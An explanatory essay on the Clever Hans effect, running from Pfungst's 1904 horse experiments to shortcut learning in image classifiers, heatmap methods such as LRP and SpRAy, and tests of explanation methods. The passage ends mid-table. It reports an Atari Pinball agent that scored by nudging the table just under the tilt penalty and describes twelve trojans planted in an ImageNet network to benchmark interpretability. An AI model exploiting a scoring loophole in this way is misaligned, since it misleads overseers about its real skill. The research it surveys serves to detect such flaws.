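# The Clever Hans effect in AI: checking for shortcuts before crediting a model with understanding

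## Clever Hans and the experiments that explained him, 1904 to 1911

The Clever Hans effect is getting right answers from a cue rather than from the ability being tested. The name comes from a horse in Berlin who seemed, around 1904, to do arithmetic but was actually responding to small movements by the people questioning him. Machine learning researchers use the term for models that get their right answers from something irrelevant to the task. A survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), mentions medical models that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality when diagnosing pneumonia or dementia. Such a model may do well on scans from the hospitals it learned from but fail on scans from another. The horse's case is worth studying closely because his investigators had to work out, without knowing the explanation,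 which tests could distinguish an ability from a good imitation of it.

### The horse and the commission

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years instructing him as one would teach a child, with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Von Osten showed him for free every day around noon in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), which explained how the horse produced his answers, lists what visitors saw. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for two fifths plus one half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, identified the discordant note in a chord, and spelled words by tapping the row and column of each letter on the chart. He also answered some strangers when von Osten was away, which made it hard to dismiss him as a circus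 act.

In September 1904 thirteen men met to examine Hans, among them the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while Busch watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. In their report, which Pfungst reprints, they ruled out tricks, and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar".

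The commission had investigated only whether von Osten was cheating, but many people took its finding to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf later called the commission a sort of court of honour for von Osten and for the zoologist Schillings, who had been exhibiting the horse with him. Even if von Osten was honest, he could still have been giving a signal that a circus manager would not recognise and that nobody had thought to look for.

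The commission tried a few questions whose answers von Osten did not know. Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten waited in the house. Schillings then left, and von Osten came back and told Hans to do a calculation with the number. Hans nearly always tapped out the original number. Other people in the courtyard had heard it, so the test did not rule out cues from them. Pfungst thought it possible that Hans was responding to one of them, but he did not regard the matter as settled.

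### Pfungst's experiments

Pfungst, a co-worker of Stumpf's at Berlin's Psychological Institute, ran the experiments from mid-October to the end of November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent in the courtyard. He first tested whether Hans could read numbers without help. If he could, he should do equally well whether or not the questioner knew the number, so Pfungst showed him numeral cards that sometimes the questioner could also see and sometimes only Hans could. In one run von Osten held up an 8 without looking at it, and Hans tapped 14. After von Osten looked and asked again, Hans tapped 8. For the next card, a 4, Hans tapped 8 before von Osten looked and 4 afterward. Because Pfungst alternated the two conditions, Hans's failures could not easily be blamed on tiredness or a bad mood.

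Pfungst also tested Hans's arithmetic. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans was to add them. Each man knew only his own number, so nobody in the tent could work out the total and give it away. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, which Pfungst put down to chance. After each attempt, the two men repeated the same sum with the total known to them, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. The known version always came second, so the extra try could have helped him, but one repetition is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

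Having narrowed the source of the answers to the people present, Pfungst tested how the answers reached Hans. He fitted the horse with blinders 15 centimetres square and had the questioner ask for a number while standing out of Hans's view, then step into view and ask again. Hans wore the blinders both times, so discomfort could not explain any difference in his answers.

| Test | Cue available | Cue removed |
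|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (questioner knows or does not know) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards (knows or does not know) | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers (total known or unknown) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number in large blinders (questioner seen or not seen) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

The two figures that popular accounts repeat, 89% and 6%, come from the last row. Toohey (2026), in *The math-solving horse who fooled scientists still haunts AI research*, gives 89% as Hans's score on "math answers". In Pfungst's book, 89% is Hans's score for tapping a requested number when he could see the questioner, and 6% is his score when the questioner was hidden. Neither figure comes from the sums. The distinction matters because the sums show that Hans needed somebody who knew the answer, while the blinders show that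 he needed to see that person.

The blinder tests also countered a favourite excuse of von Osten's circle, who held that Hans could sense when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played jokes. That excuse could explain any failure in the first three rows, but not in the fourth, where the questioner knew the number.

A control is a test condition that removes or varies one possible cue to see whether performance depends on it, and a poor one can easily mislead. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, which stuck out from the head, and Hans strained to peer round them. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Counting them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, raises the score for "blindfold" answers from 24% to about 53%, which makes it look as if Hans could answer without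 seeing anyone.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and trunk slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's jerk measured a fifth of a millimetre at most. Observers with stopwatches tried to confirm that the jerk came before the horse's last movement. It mostly did for Schillings and for Pfungst himself, but the timings for von Osten were inconsistent. In one early series, all eight measurements came out in the wrong order, and the right order came to predominate only with practice. A determined sceptic could therefore still have doubted the explanation on the basis of observation alone.

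Pfungst settled the question by producing the cue on purpose. When he stooped, Hans tapped, even if no one had asked a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the 20th tap, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests went the same way. Pfungst's book describes these tests, although some later critics have written that he never used the cue to force wrong answers. Leaning further forward made Hans tap faster in 31 of 34 tests. His habit of tapping faster for large numbers had been taken as a sign of intelligence, but it occurred because questioners bent lower when they expected a long wait.

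It was still unclear whether von Osten had trained the horse to take these signals and was lying about it. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's place. Twenty-five people, none of whom knew the purpose, stood beside him one at a time and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched for a sign to stop. Twenty-three of them made the same involuntary movements he had seen in the courtyard, and none of the participants worked out what he was looking at. Pfungst also found that, long after he had discovered the signal, he could still give it to Hans unintentionally just by concentrating on the number. An honest questioner could therefore cue the horse as readily as a fraud could, and his sincerity would make him more convincing. Von Osten's honesty, which had taken up so much of the commission's time, had little bearing on whether Hans could count.

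Von Osten was furious with the horse when the blinder tests failed, but by the next day he believed in him as firmly as ever. He soon forbade further experiments. Surprisingly, the explanation did little to keep other people from making the same mistake. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) describes how Karl Krall, a jeweller who took over Hans when von Osten died in 1909, taught new stallions to extract roots and convinced a series of eminent visitors. The psychologist Édouard Claparède wrote that the conditions "absolutely rule out" signals, intentional or not, though he later changed his mind. Krall turned down three requests from Pfungst to test the animals. In 1913 a professional conjurer named Faustinus gained access to the horses and noticed that one of them, Muhamed, worked only when he could perceive the groom. Faustinus identified a slight shake of the groom's head as the signal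 to stop, and could then make Muhamed answer correctly or incorrectly as he chose. Krall stopped the inquiry before Faustinus had explained the other horses. Because the groom had always been nearby, the years of demonstrations provided no evidence that the horses could answer without signals.

### What animal researchers did with the lesson

The standard precaution is blinding, which means that whoever deals with the animal or scores its response does not know which response is correct. Michael Beran, who studies cognition in primates, learned this as a graduate student testing chimpanzees at a computer, when his supervisors told him never to look at the screen while the animals worked. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complained that journals were still publishing studies in which one person set out the choices, watched the animal choose and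 wrote down the result. He rejected the assurance that the experimenter "looked straight ahead" and gave nothing away, because Pfungst had shown that people cannot vouch for this. He preferred to have one person prepare the trial without seeing the response, and another see the response without knowing what it should be. He also cited an experiment in which handlers of detection dogs reported more alerts at spots where they wrongly believed there was a scent.

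Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 toys and balls, passed a test of this kind. Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, sorted 200 of these objects at random into sets of ten and laid out one set at a time in a room while Rico and his owner waited elsewhere. The owner then asked for two items, one after the other. Rico went alone to fetch them and could not see anyone while he chose, so he could not have taken a cue at the moment of choosing, as Hans had at the moment of stopping. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected from guessing.

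That result covers only familiar names. In a second test, Rico heard a word he had never met and had to choose among seven familiar toys and one new one. He picked the new toy in 7 of 10 sessions, and Kaminski and colleagues took this as a sign that he had linked the word to the object. But a dog can make that choice by ruling out the familiar toys, without learning the new word, and shutting out the owner's cues does not exclude this explanation. *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, a 2021 study, argues that this part of the work lacked the necessary controls and that dogs are unlikely to learn names quickly in tasks of this type, though the study's own two dogs did learn them quickly in other, more social conditions.

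The opposite mistake is to deny animals any ability because they might be following cues. Pfungst anticipated this and wrote that his results gave no support to "over-critical investigators" who wanted to return to Descartes's view of animals as machines. Irene Pepperberg, who worked with the grey parrot Alex, has argued that some abilities appear only in a social setting, so isolating an animal to exclude cues may also keep the ability from appearing. *Popperian Dogs*, a March 2026 review, credits Rico with inference by elimination and warns against underestimating at least a minority of dogs. It is difficult to say how often excess caution has hidden a real ability. The better answer to both worries is to run the control and accept the result. A 2023 study of 20 dogs, *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)*, put a panel between owner and objects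 in half of its conditions. The dogs as a group did better than chance, and the panel made no difference to their performance.

### The same problem in training data

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable settings. It learns from examples called training data, such as photographs of birds labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". Training changes the settings until the model's answers match the labels. Because the model might have only memorised those photographs, developers keep others out of training and grade the model on them. These unseen photographs are called the test data.

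Waterbirds usually appear in front of water. If the task is to recognise the bird, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls the link between background and label a spurious correlation, meaning a link between the right answer and a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the intended task. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Some of these links exist in the world, like the one between birds and their habitats. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries the same photographer's signature. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its answers on either sort of link. Training allows this because it rewards matching the labels, regardless of how the model does so. If the background is easier to pick up than the shape of a bill, the model will tend to learn the background.

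Von Osten's noon exhibitions could not show whether Hans understood the questions, because each new visitor saw him under the conditions in which he had always succeeded. Testing a model on pictures from the same source as its training data has the same defect. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a collection are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A model that ignores the bird and reports the background gets 95% of the training pictures right. If a random fifth of the collection is set aside as test data, the same proportions hold there, so the model scores about 95% again. A model that recognised birds with a 5% error rate would get the same score. Ten times as many test pictures from the same source would make the score more precise but still not distinguish the two models.

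Pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land would distinguish the two models. The background model gets all of them wrong, while the bird model does as well as before. One in twenty test pictures is already of this kind, but that is too few to change the overall score much, so the difference is easy to miss unless somebody sorts the errors by background. When the shortcut is a photographer's signature, the test data may contain no pictures in which the signature and the subject appear separately, and then sorting the errors won't help. A classifier of horse photographs later turned out to depend on such a mark.

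In one respect, cues are harder to control for in AI models than they were with Hans. Automatic grading against stored labels already meets Beran's demand for blinding, because there is no questioner whose movements could give away the answer. But the cue is in the pictures themselves, and researchers must suspect which part of a picture it is before they can build a control.

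## The 2019 paper that found shortcuts in image classifiers and game players

The marked horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that computer-vision researchers used for years to compare their models. The task is to tell which of twenty kinds of object a picture contains. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on this task. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edges and textures in small patches of a picture, summarises them as one long list of numbers, and scores each class by a weighted sum of that list. The other was a deep neural network, which passes the picture through many layers of simple units called neurons. It was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC.

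The scores below are average precision. A model ranks all the test pictures by its score for a class, and it gets 100% if every picture that contains the object ranks above every picture that does not.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

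The network scored much higher on average, but the two models scored about the same on horses. They relied on different parts of the pictures, so their similar scores did not show that they had learned to recognise horses equally well. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered this with an explanation method, a technique for identifying which parts of an input a model's output relied on.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation makes a heatmap

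The method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which members of the group had published in 2015. It takes the model's score for a class, say "horse", and divides it among the pixels of the picture. Coloured according to their shares, the pixels form a heatmap. The shares have to add up to the score, which is LRP's conservation rule:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for picture $x$, and $R_p$, the relevance of pixel $p$, is that pixel's share. LRP works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

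$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The contribution $z_{ij}$ is typically the activity of neuron $i$ multiplied by the strength of its connection to neuron $j$.

An invented model has three inputs (a tag, an ear and a patch of grass) connected to the output through two neurons, A and B. The tag contributes 3 to A and the ear contributes 1. The ear and the grass each contribute 1 to B. A contributes 8 to the output and B contributes 2, so the score for "horse" is 10. Passing the score backwards gives A 8 and B 2. A's 8 is split three to one, with 6 going to the tag and 2 to the ear. B's 2 is split evenly between the ear and the grass. The final shares are 6 for the tag, 3 for the ear and 1 for the grass, which add up to the original 10. A heatmap of this model would be brightest at the tag.

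Contributions can also be negative, when something in the picture counts against "horse". If the positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) prevents this in the Fisher vector model by adding a constant to the denominator. Some relevance is then lost between layers, so the conservation rule no longer holds exactly, but the heatmaps were better. The group judged this by covering regions with noise, starting with the most relevant, and measuring how fast the model's score fell. It fell faster than when they covered regions in random order.

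### The tag in the corner

On one of the horse pictures, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The group went through the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same online archive of horse photos, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade.

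A heatmap only suggests a shortcut, and later researchers have questioned how far to trust heatmaps, but editing the picture can confirm it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues painted out the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. Pfungst had done a similar test when he stooped to make Hans tap. Adding the cue is better evidence than removing it, because painting over part of a picture could change a model's answer for other reasons, but there is no obvious reason for a model to classify a slightly altered car as a horse unless it treats the tag as a sign of one.

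A few edited pictures might be unusual, so the group also split the horse pictures in the test data into those with a tag and those without. The Fisher vector model detected a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was there. The tag made little difference for the network.

The tag cannot explain how the Fisher vector model classified the four-fifths of horse pictures that lack it. Many of those pictures show riding competitions, and in them the model's heatmaps were bright on the wooden hurdles. The network's heatmaps were bright on the rider's knees and on the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump. Comparing scores would not reveal this difference, because both models did better on pictures with hurdles. The group did not edit the hurdles out to check, so the evidence for the difference comes only from the heatmaps.

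Similarly, the Fisher vector model identified boats largely by the water in the lower part of the picture. When the group tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land, it labeled the picture "aeroplane". For the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference, though they did not test them separately. The Fisher vector classifier describes several regions of the picture separately, which makes it easy to weight heavily whatever regularly appears in one corner. The network had already learned about zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, so it had better features to use. The group also concluded that the Fisher vector model "does not truly understand the concept of a horse". The edits show that the model depended on the tag, but not whether that dependence rules out understanding.

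### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

All of this required somebody to look at heatmaps one at a time, which is impractical for a large collection. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the heatmaps first, so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a 20×20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. (Grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 gave much the same results.)
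3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, meaning the few heatmaps that most resemble it.
4. Record the links in a matrix $W$, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. Put the number of links that each heatmap has on the diagonal of a second matrix, $D$. Subtract to get the Laplacian, $L = D - W$.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of $L$, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump indicates the number of clusters.
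6. Have a person look at the clusters and work out what each one has in common.

Step 5 is easier to follow with an example of six heatmaps whose links form two separate triangles. If each heatmap has a number, multiplying by $L$ replaces that number with the sum of its differences from its neighbours' numbers. The result is zero everywhere if the three numbers within each triangle are equal, even if the two triangles have different numbers, because no link joins them. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain patterns of numbers without otherwise changing them, so $L$ has two eigenvalues of zero, one for each triangle. The full list of eigenvalues is 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters.

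Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate groups. If a single link joins the two triangles, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56, and the largest jump still comes after the second. In their experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which let them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The group identified four strategies in the clusters:

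- a horse with its rider
- the tag in a portrait-format picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- the tag in a landscape-format picture

The tag probably appears twice because the shape of the picture affects where the tag lands on the grid. For the network's horse heatmaps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first one, as expected if the heatmaps all belonged to one group. The researchers got the same result when they ran the analysis on the horse pictures instead of the heatmaps. The tag covers too few pixels to make the pictures look alike.

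Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produced this summary "without any human interaction", but only the grouping was automatic. A person still had to recognise the bright corner as a copyright tag and decide that the tag should not count as evidence of a horse.

The tag was also already known by then. Bach and colleagues had reported it in 2015, after inspecting heatmaps by hand, and had tried removing it. (Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person.) The horse pictures were therefore a useful check on SpRAy, since the group knew what it should find, but they could not show that it would find anything new.

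### The aeroplanes and their borders

SpRAy did reveal a flaw in the neural network, which until then had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so the group had scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the pixels at the edge, a common practice called padding. This gave a wide photograph of a plane in flight bands of smooth blue above and below.

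The gaps between eigenvalues were unusually large for the network's aeroplane heatmaps, and in one small cluster of these heatmaps the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this border pattern earlier, when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand.

To test the suspicion, they made the pictures square in other ways and measured the average change in the network's score for "aeroplane". Every alternative lowered the score on pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise in the borders lowered it most, followed by a plain border in a random colour, cropping to a square, and a plain sky-blue border.

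That order fits a model that responds to smooth, sky-coloured borders, but the drop in score with noise is not conclusive, because noise might disturb the network whatever the picture shows. Pictures without aeroplanes are a better test. On those, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the score for "aeroplane", while noise, cropping and mirroring the edge of the picture lowered it. Plain borders also had more effect on about 3,800 landscape-format pictures, which get them at the top and bottom, than on about 900 portrait-format ones, which get them at the sides. This is consistent with the network having learned the cue from photographs of the sky.

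The network relied less on the padding than the Fisher vector model did on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that the network "does not dominantly depend on it" to recognise aeroplanes, and most of the relevance in its aeroplane heatmaps fell on the planes. The experiments measured changes in the average score but did not count the aeroplanes that the network missed once the borders changed, so it is hard to tell how many of its right answers came from the padding. The group expected false alarms if somebody connected the network to a camera pointing at the sky, but they did not test this.

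### Breakout and Pinball

The 2019 paper also applied LRP to neural networks that play Atari video games. These networks learn through reinforcement learning. Each network receives the pixels on the screen and tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more points.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues saved 200 versions of the network during training and ran each on the same 500 frames of play. They measured each object's relevance, adjusted for its size, and averaged the results over six training runs. The ball's relevance rose first, and the paddle's rose a little later. After 40 to 50 rounds of training, relevance rose at the sides of the wall, where the network had begun to dig a tunnel. Human players dig tunnels too, because a ball that gets through one bounces around above the bricks and scores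 quickly.

The group interpreted this as the network developing a strategy, but they also recorded a failure that fits poorly with that interpretation. Late in a game, if the ball was lost while the paddle was far from the centre, the network kept choosing "right" with the paddle already against the edge and never pressed the button for a new ball. The game stayed stuck until one of the random moves that the set-up makes 10% of the time restarted it. The evidence for the strategy also depended on the explanation method. An older method, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed, gave the tunnel no weight.

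In Pinball, the network scored better than humans without using the flippers. It nudged the table instead, gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty for shaking it too hard. It steered the ball four times through a passage at the top right, which earned an extra ball, then moved the ball to a similar passage on the left and sent it through repeatedly. The heatmaps were bright on the icons that count the passes until the fourth pass, and then on the left-hand passage, while the flippers stayed dark throughout.

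Whether this is a Clever Hans effect depends on what the score was meant to measure. In the main text, Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network learned to "abuse" the nudging threshold, and they count the case among those that people would consider cheating. In the supplement, however, they describe nudging as a clever way for the network to collect points.

It seems better to call the nudging a loophole than a Clever Hans effect. The game allows nudging, and the training rewarded only points, which nudging earns. The copyright tag merely happened to accompany the horses, whereas sending the ball through the passage is exactly what the game rewards. The term "Clever Hans effect" seems to fit only when someone offers the score as proof that the network is skilled with the flippers or could play on a real table, which would tilt after a few strong shoves. Making the simulated table tilt more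 easily would be a fair test of that claim. The group predicted that such a change would make the network play badly, but they did not run the experiment.

### Removing shortcuts

Researchers can try to remove a shortcut once they have found it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020; journal version 2022), Anders, Weber and colleagues first extended SpRAy to the thousand classes of ImageNet. That produced too many lists of eigenvalues to compare by eye, so they scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separated into clusters and started with the highest scores. They found a group of garbage truck pictures with the same watermark, and a group of pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, in which much of the relevance fell on the heads of shop mannequins.

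A high number was a good sign that a class contained a shortcut, but a low number did not rule one out. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, the group coloured some examples of one digit and trained a model on them, then repeated this for each of the ten digits. SpRAy detected most of the colour shortcuts but missed at least one that a model had learned. It could also flag pictures with nothing wrong with them. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, reflected a shortcut.

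Anders and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add the cue to pictures from other classes and train the model a little longer, so that the cue no longer pointed to any one class. This worked well for a jigsaw pattern that appeared on many of the jigsaw-puzzle pictures. When they stamped the pattern on every test picture, the untreated model's accuracy collapsed, while the treated model's accuracy was about 50%. The remedy made hardly any difference for the garbage-truck watermark, but stamping that watermark on the test pictures had barely reduced accuracy even without the remedy.

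The other remedy needs no retraining. It finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, then fixes the activity along that direction at its average for pictures without the cue. The group tried this on a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. In its training data, coloured sticking plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so the model might classify a cancer as harmless because there was a plaster next to it. After the correction, relevance in the example pictures moved from the plasters to the moles. The numerical results for this remedy are less persuasive than the example pictures, because the group tested it by adding the same direction that it then removed.

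The method did less well on a model that sorted faces into male and female and relied partly on shirt collars. Suppressing the collars also suppressed uncovered ears, which often appear in the same photographs, and overall accuracy fell. Accuracy is likely to fall somewhat even when a remedy works, because the test pictures also contain the shortcut and the model can no longer use it. Anders and colleagues therefore also checked the heatmaps, since accuracy on those pictures is not enough to tell a repaired model from a damaged one.

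## Judging explanation methods by the flaws they find

Anders and colleagues used heatmaps to check their repairs, which makes sense only if a heatmap shows what a model relies on. A heatmap may look right only because it matches people's expectations. If a model labels a picture "horse" and the bright area covers the horse, people tend to believe the heatmap because they recognise horses that way themselves. Finding the copyright tag was better evidence for heatmaps, because nobody had expected it and editing the pictures confirmed that the model relied on it. On this view, people have reason to trust an explanation method when they have used it to discover flaws they did not know about.

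Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that researchers have published many explanation methods but have found few unknown bugs with them. Unknown bugs are also hard to use as a test, because someone who inspects a model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the method has failed. Casper and colleagues therefore planted the flaws themselves and checked whether people could find them.

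### Twelve planted flaws

The researchers put twelve "trojans", each a link between a trigger and a wrong answer, into a network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain. The other four were everyday objects. For example, the researchers relabelled some pictures that already contained a fork as "cicada", and the network learned the connection.

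The group first tried 16 methods that score the parts of a picture, as heatmaps do, on pictures that contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no information about the model. The test was easier than a real search, since someone looking for an unknown flaw may have no pictures that contain the trigger.

The researchers then tested nine methods that need no such pictures, because they generate images designed to make the model give a particular answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods beat this, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and no method was generally successful with the style triggers.

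Casper and colleagues were unsure how much a failure here should count against a method. There were only twelve trojans, and the results may depend on the survey's design. But models tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural flaws may be harder to find. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited other researchers to try the benchmark, calls such tests a "basic sanity check".

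### Controls for the explanation methods

Pfungst compared Hans's answers when the questioner knew the number with his answers when the questioner did not. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a similar comparison on explanation methods. They replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made new heatmaps as they went. A randomised network has lost what it learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot have depended on that learning.

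Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM kept producing nearly the same heatmaps while more of the network was randomized. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed the check, as did GradCAM. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random. The scores had changed from positive to negative in many places, but somebody looking at the picture could easily have missed this.

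In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the first check to rank methods. Five of the six had worked on the 2019 Clever Hans paper, and LRP is one of the methods that score poorly on the check. They argue that the check rewards noise, because it gives a good score when the heatmaps before and after randomisation look different, and two heatmaps of pure noise always do. They also object that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a picture,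 the upper layers cannot use it, so an accurate heatmap should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how the network's answer changed. LRP and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, whereas the randomisation check had ranked them below it. Their objections seem right when it comes to ranking methods. But they accept that a good explanation should depend on what the model has learned, and a heatmap that hardly changes even when the whole network is random still needs explaining.

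Other explanation methods have the same problem as heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on that activity could partly predict this.

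A standard correction would remove the correlations. It is harder to deal with results that are well above chance but no better than the same method gets from a random network. *Dead Salmons* therefore recommends running every analysis on randomised networks too. Twenty are enough for a basic test, because if the method had found nothing real, the trained network would beat all twenty about one time in 21, or just under 5%.

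The paper argues that tests of usefulness also need this kind of comparison. Someone who called every model flawed would find every planted flaw, so a fair test must include sound models.

### The 2022 test of hidden shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included sound models as well as flawed ones. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and name dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they planted a cue that appeared with only one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on those of children who had not reached puberty.

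They then measured how far each model depended on the cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for picture $x$, $c$ is the cue, and $j$ is the class it accompanied in training. If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The group called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

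For heatmaps, the group used a standard measure of how alike two images look, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They made three comparisons:

- **Known shortcut:** the spurious model's heatmap for a picture with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the two models' heatmaps for a picture without the cue. A high score is bad, because the flawed model looks like the sound one.
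- **False alarm:** the two models' heatmaps for a picture with the cue. A high score is again bad. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

The results for the tag, using the plain gradient, were:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm (normal model against ideal) | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
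| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it. In the dog pictures, the normal model's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better than the spurious model's did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until somebody tests this by editing the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. None of the four heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

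Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps did not help detect the tag when it was absent from the pictures, but their figures support this less clearly. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the two models' heatmaps for hands and knees did differ. However, an auditor usually has no sound model to compare with the one being checked, and even with one might not know what the difference meant.

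They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control group, only the model's answers. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture to make a heatmap. TCAV measures how sensitive the model is to a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". The third method lists the training pictures that most influenced an answer. The median ratings were:

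| Explanation | Normal, not told | Spurious, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, told |
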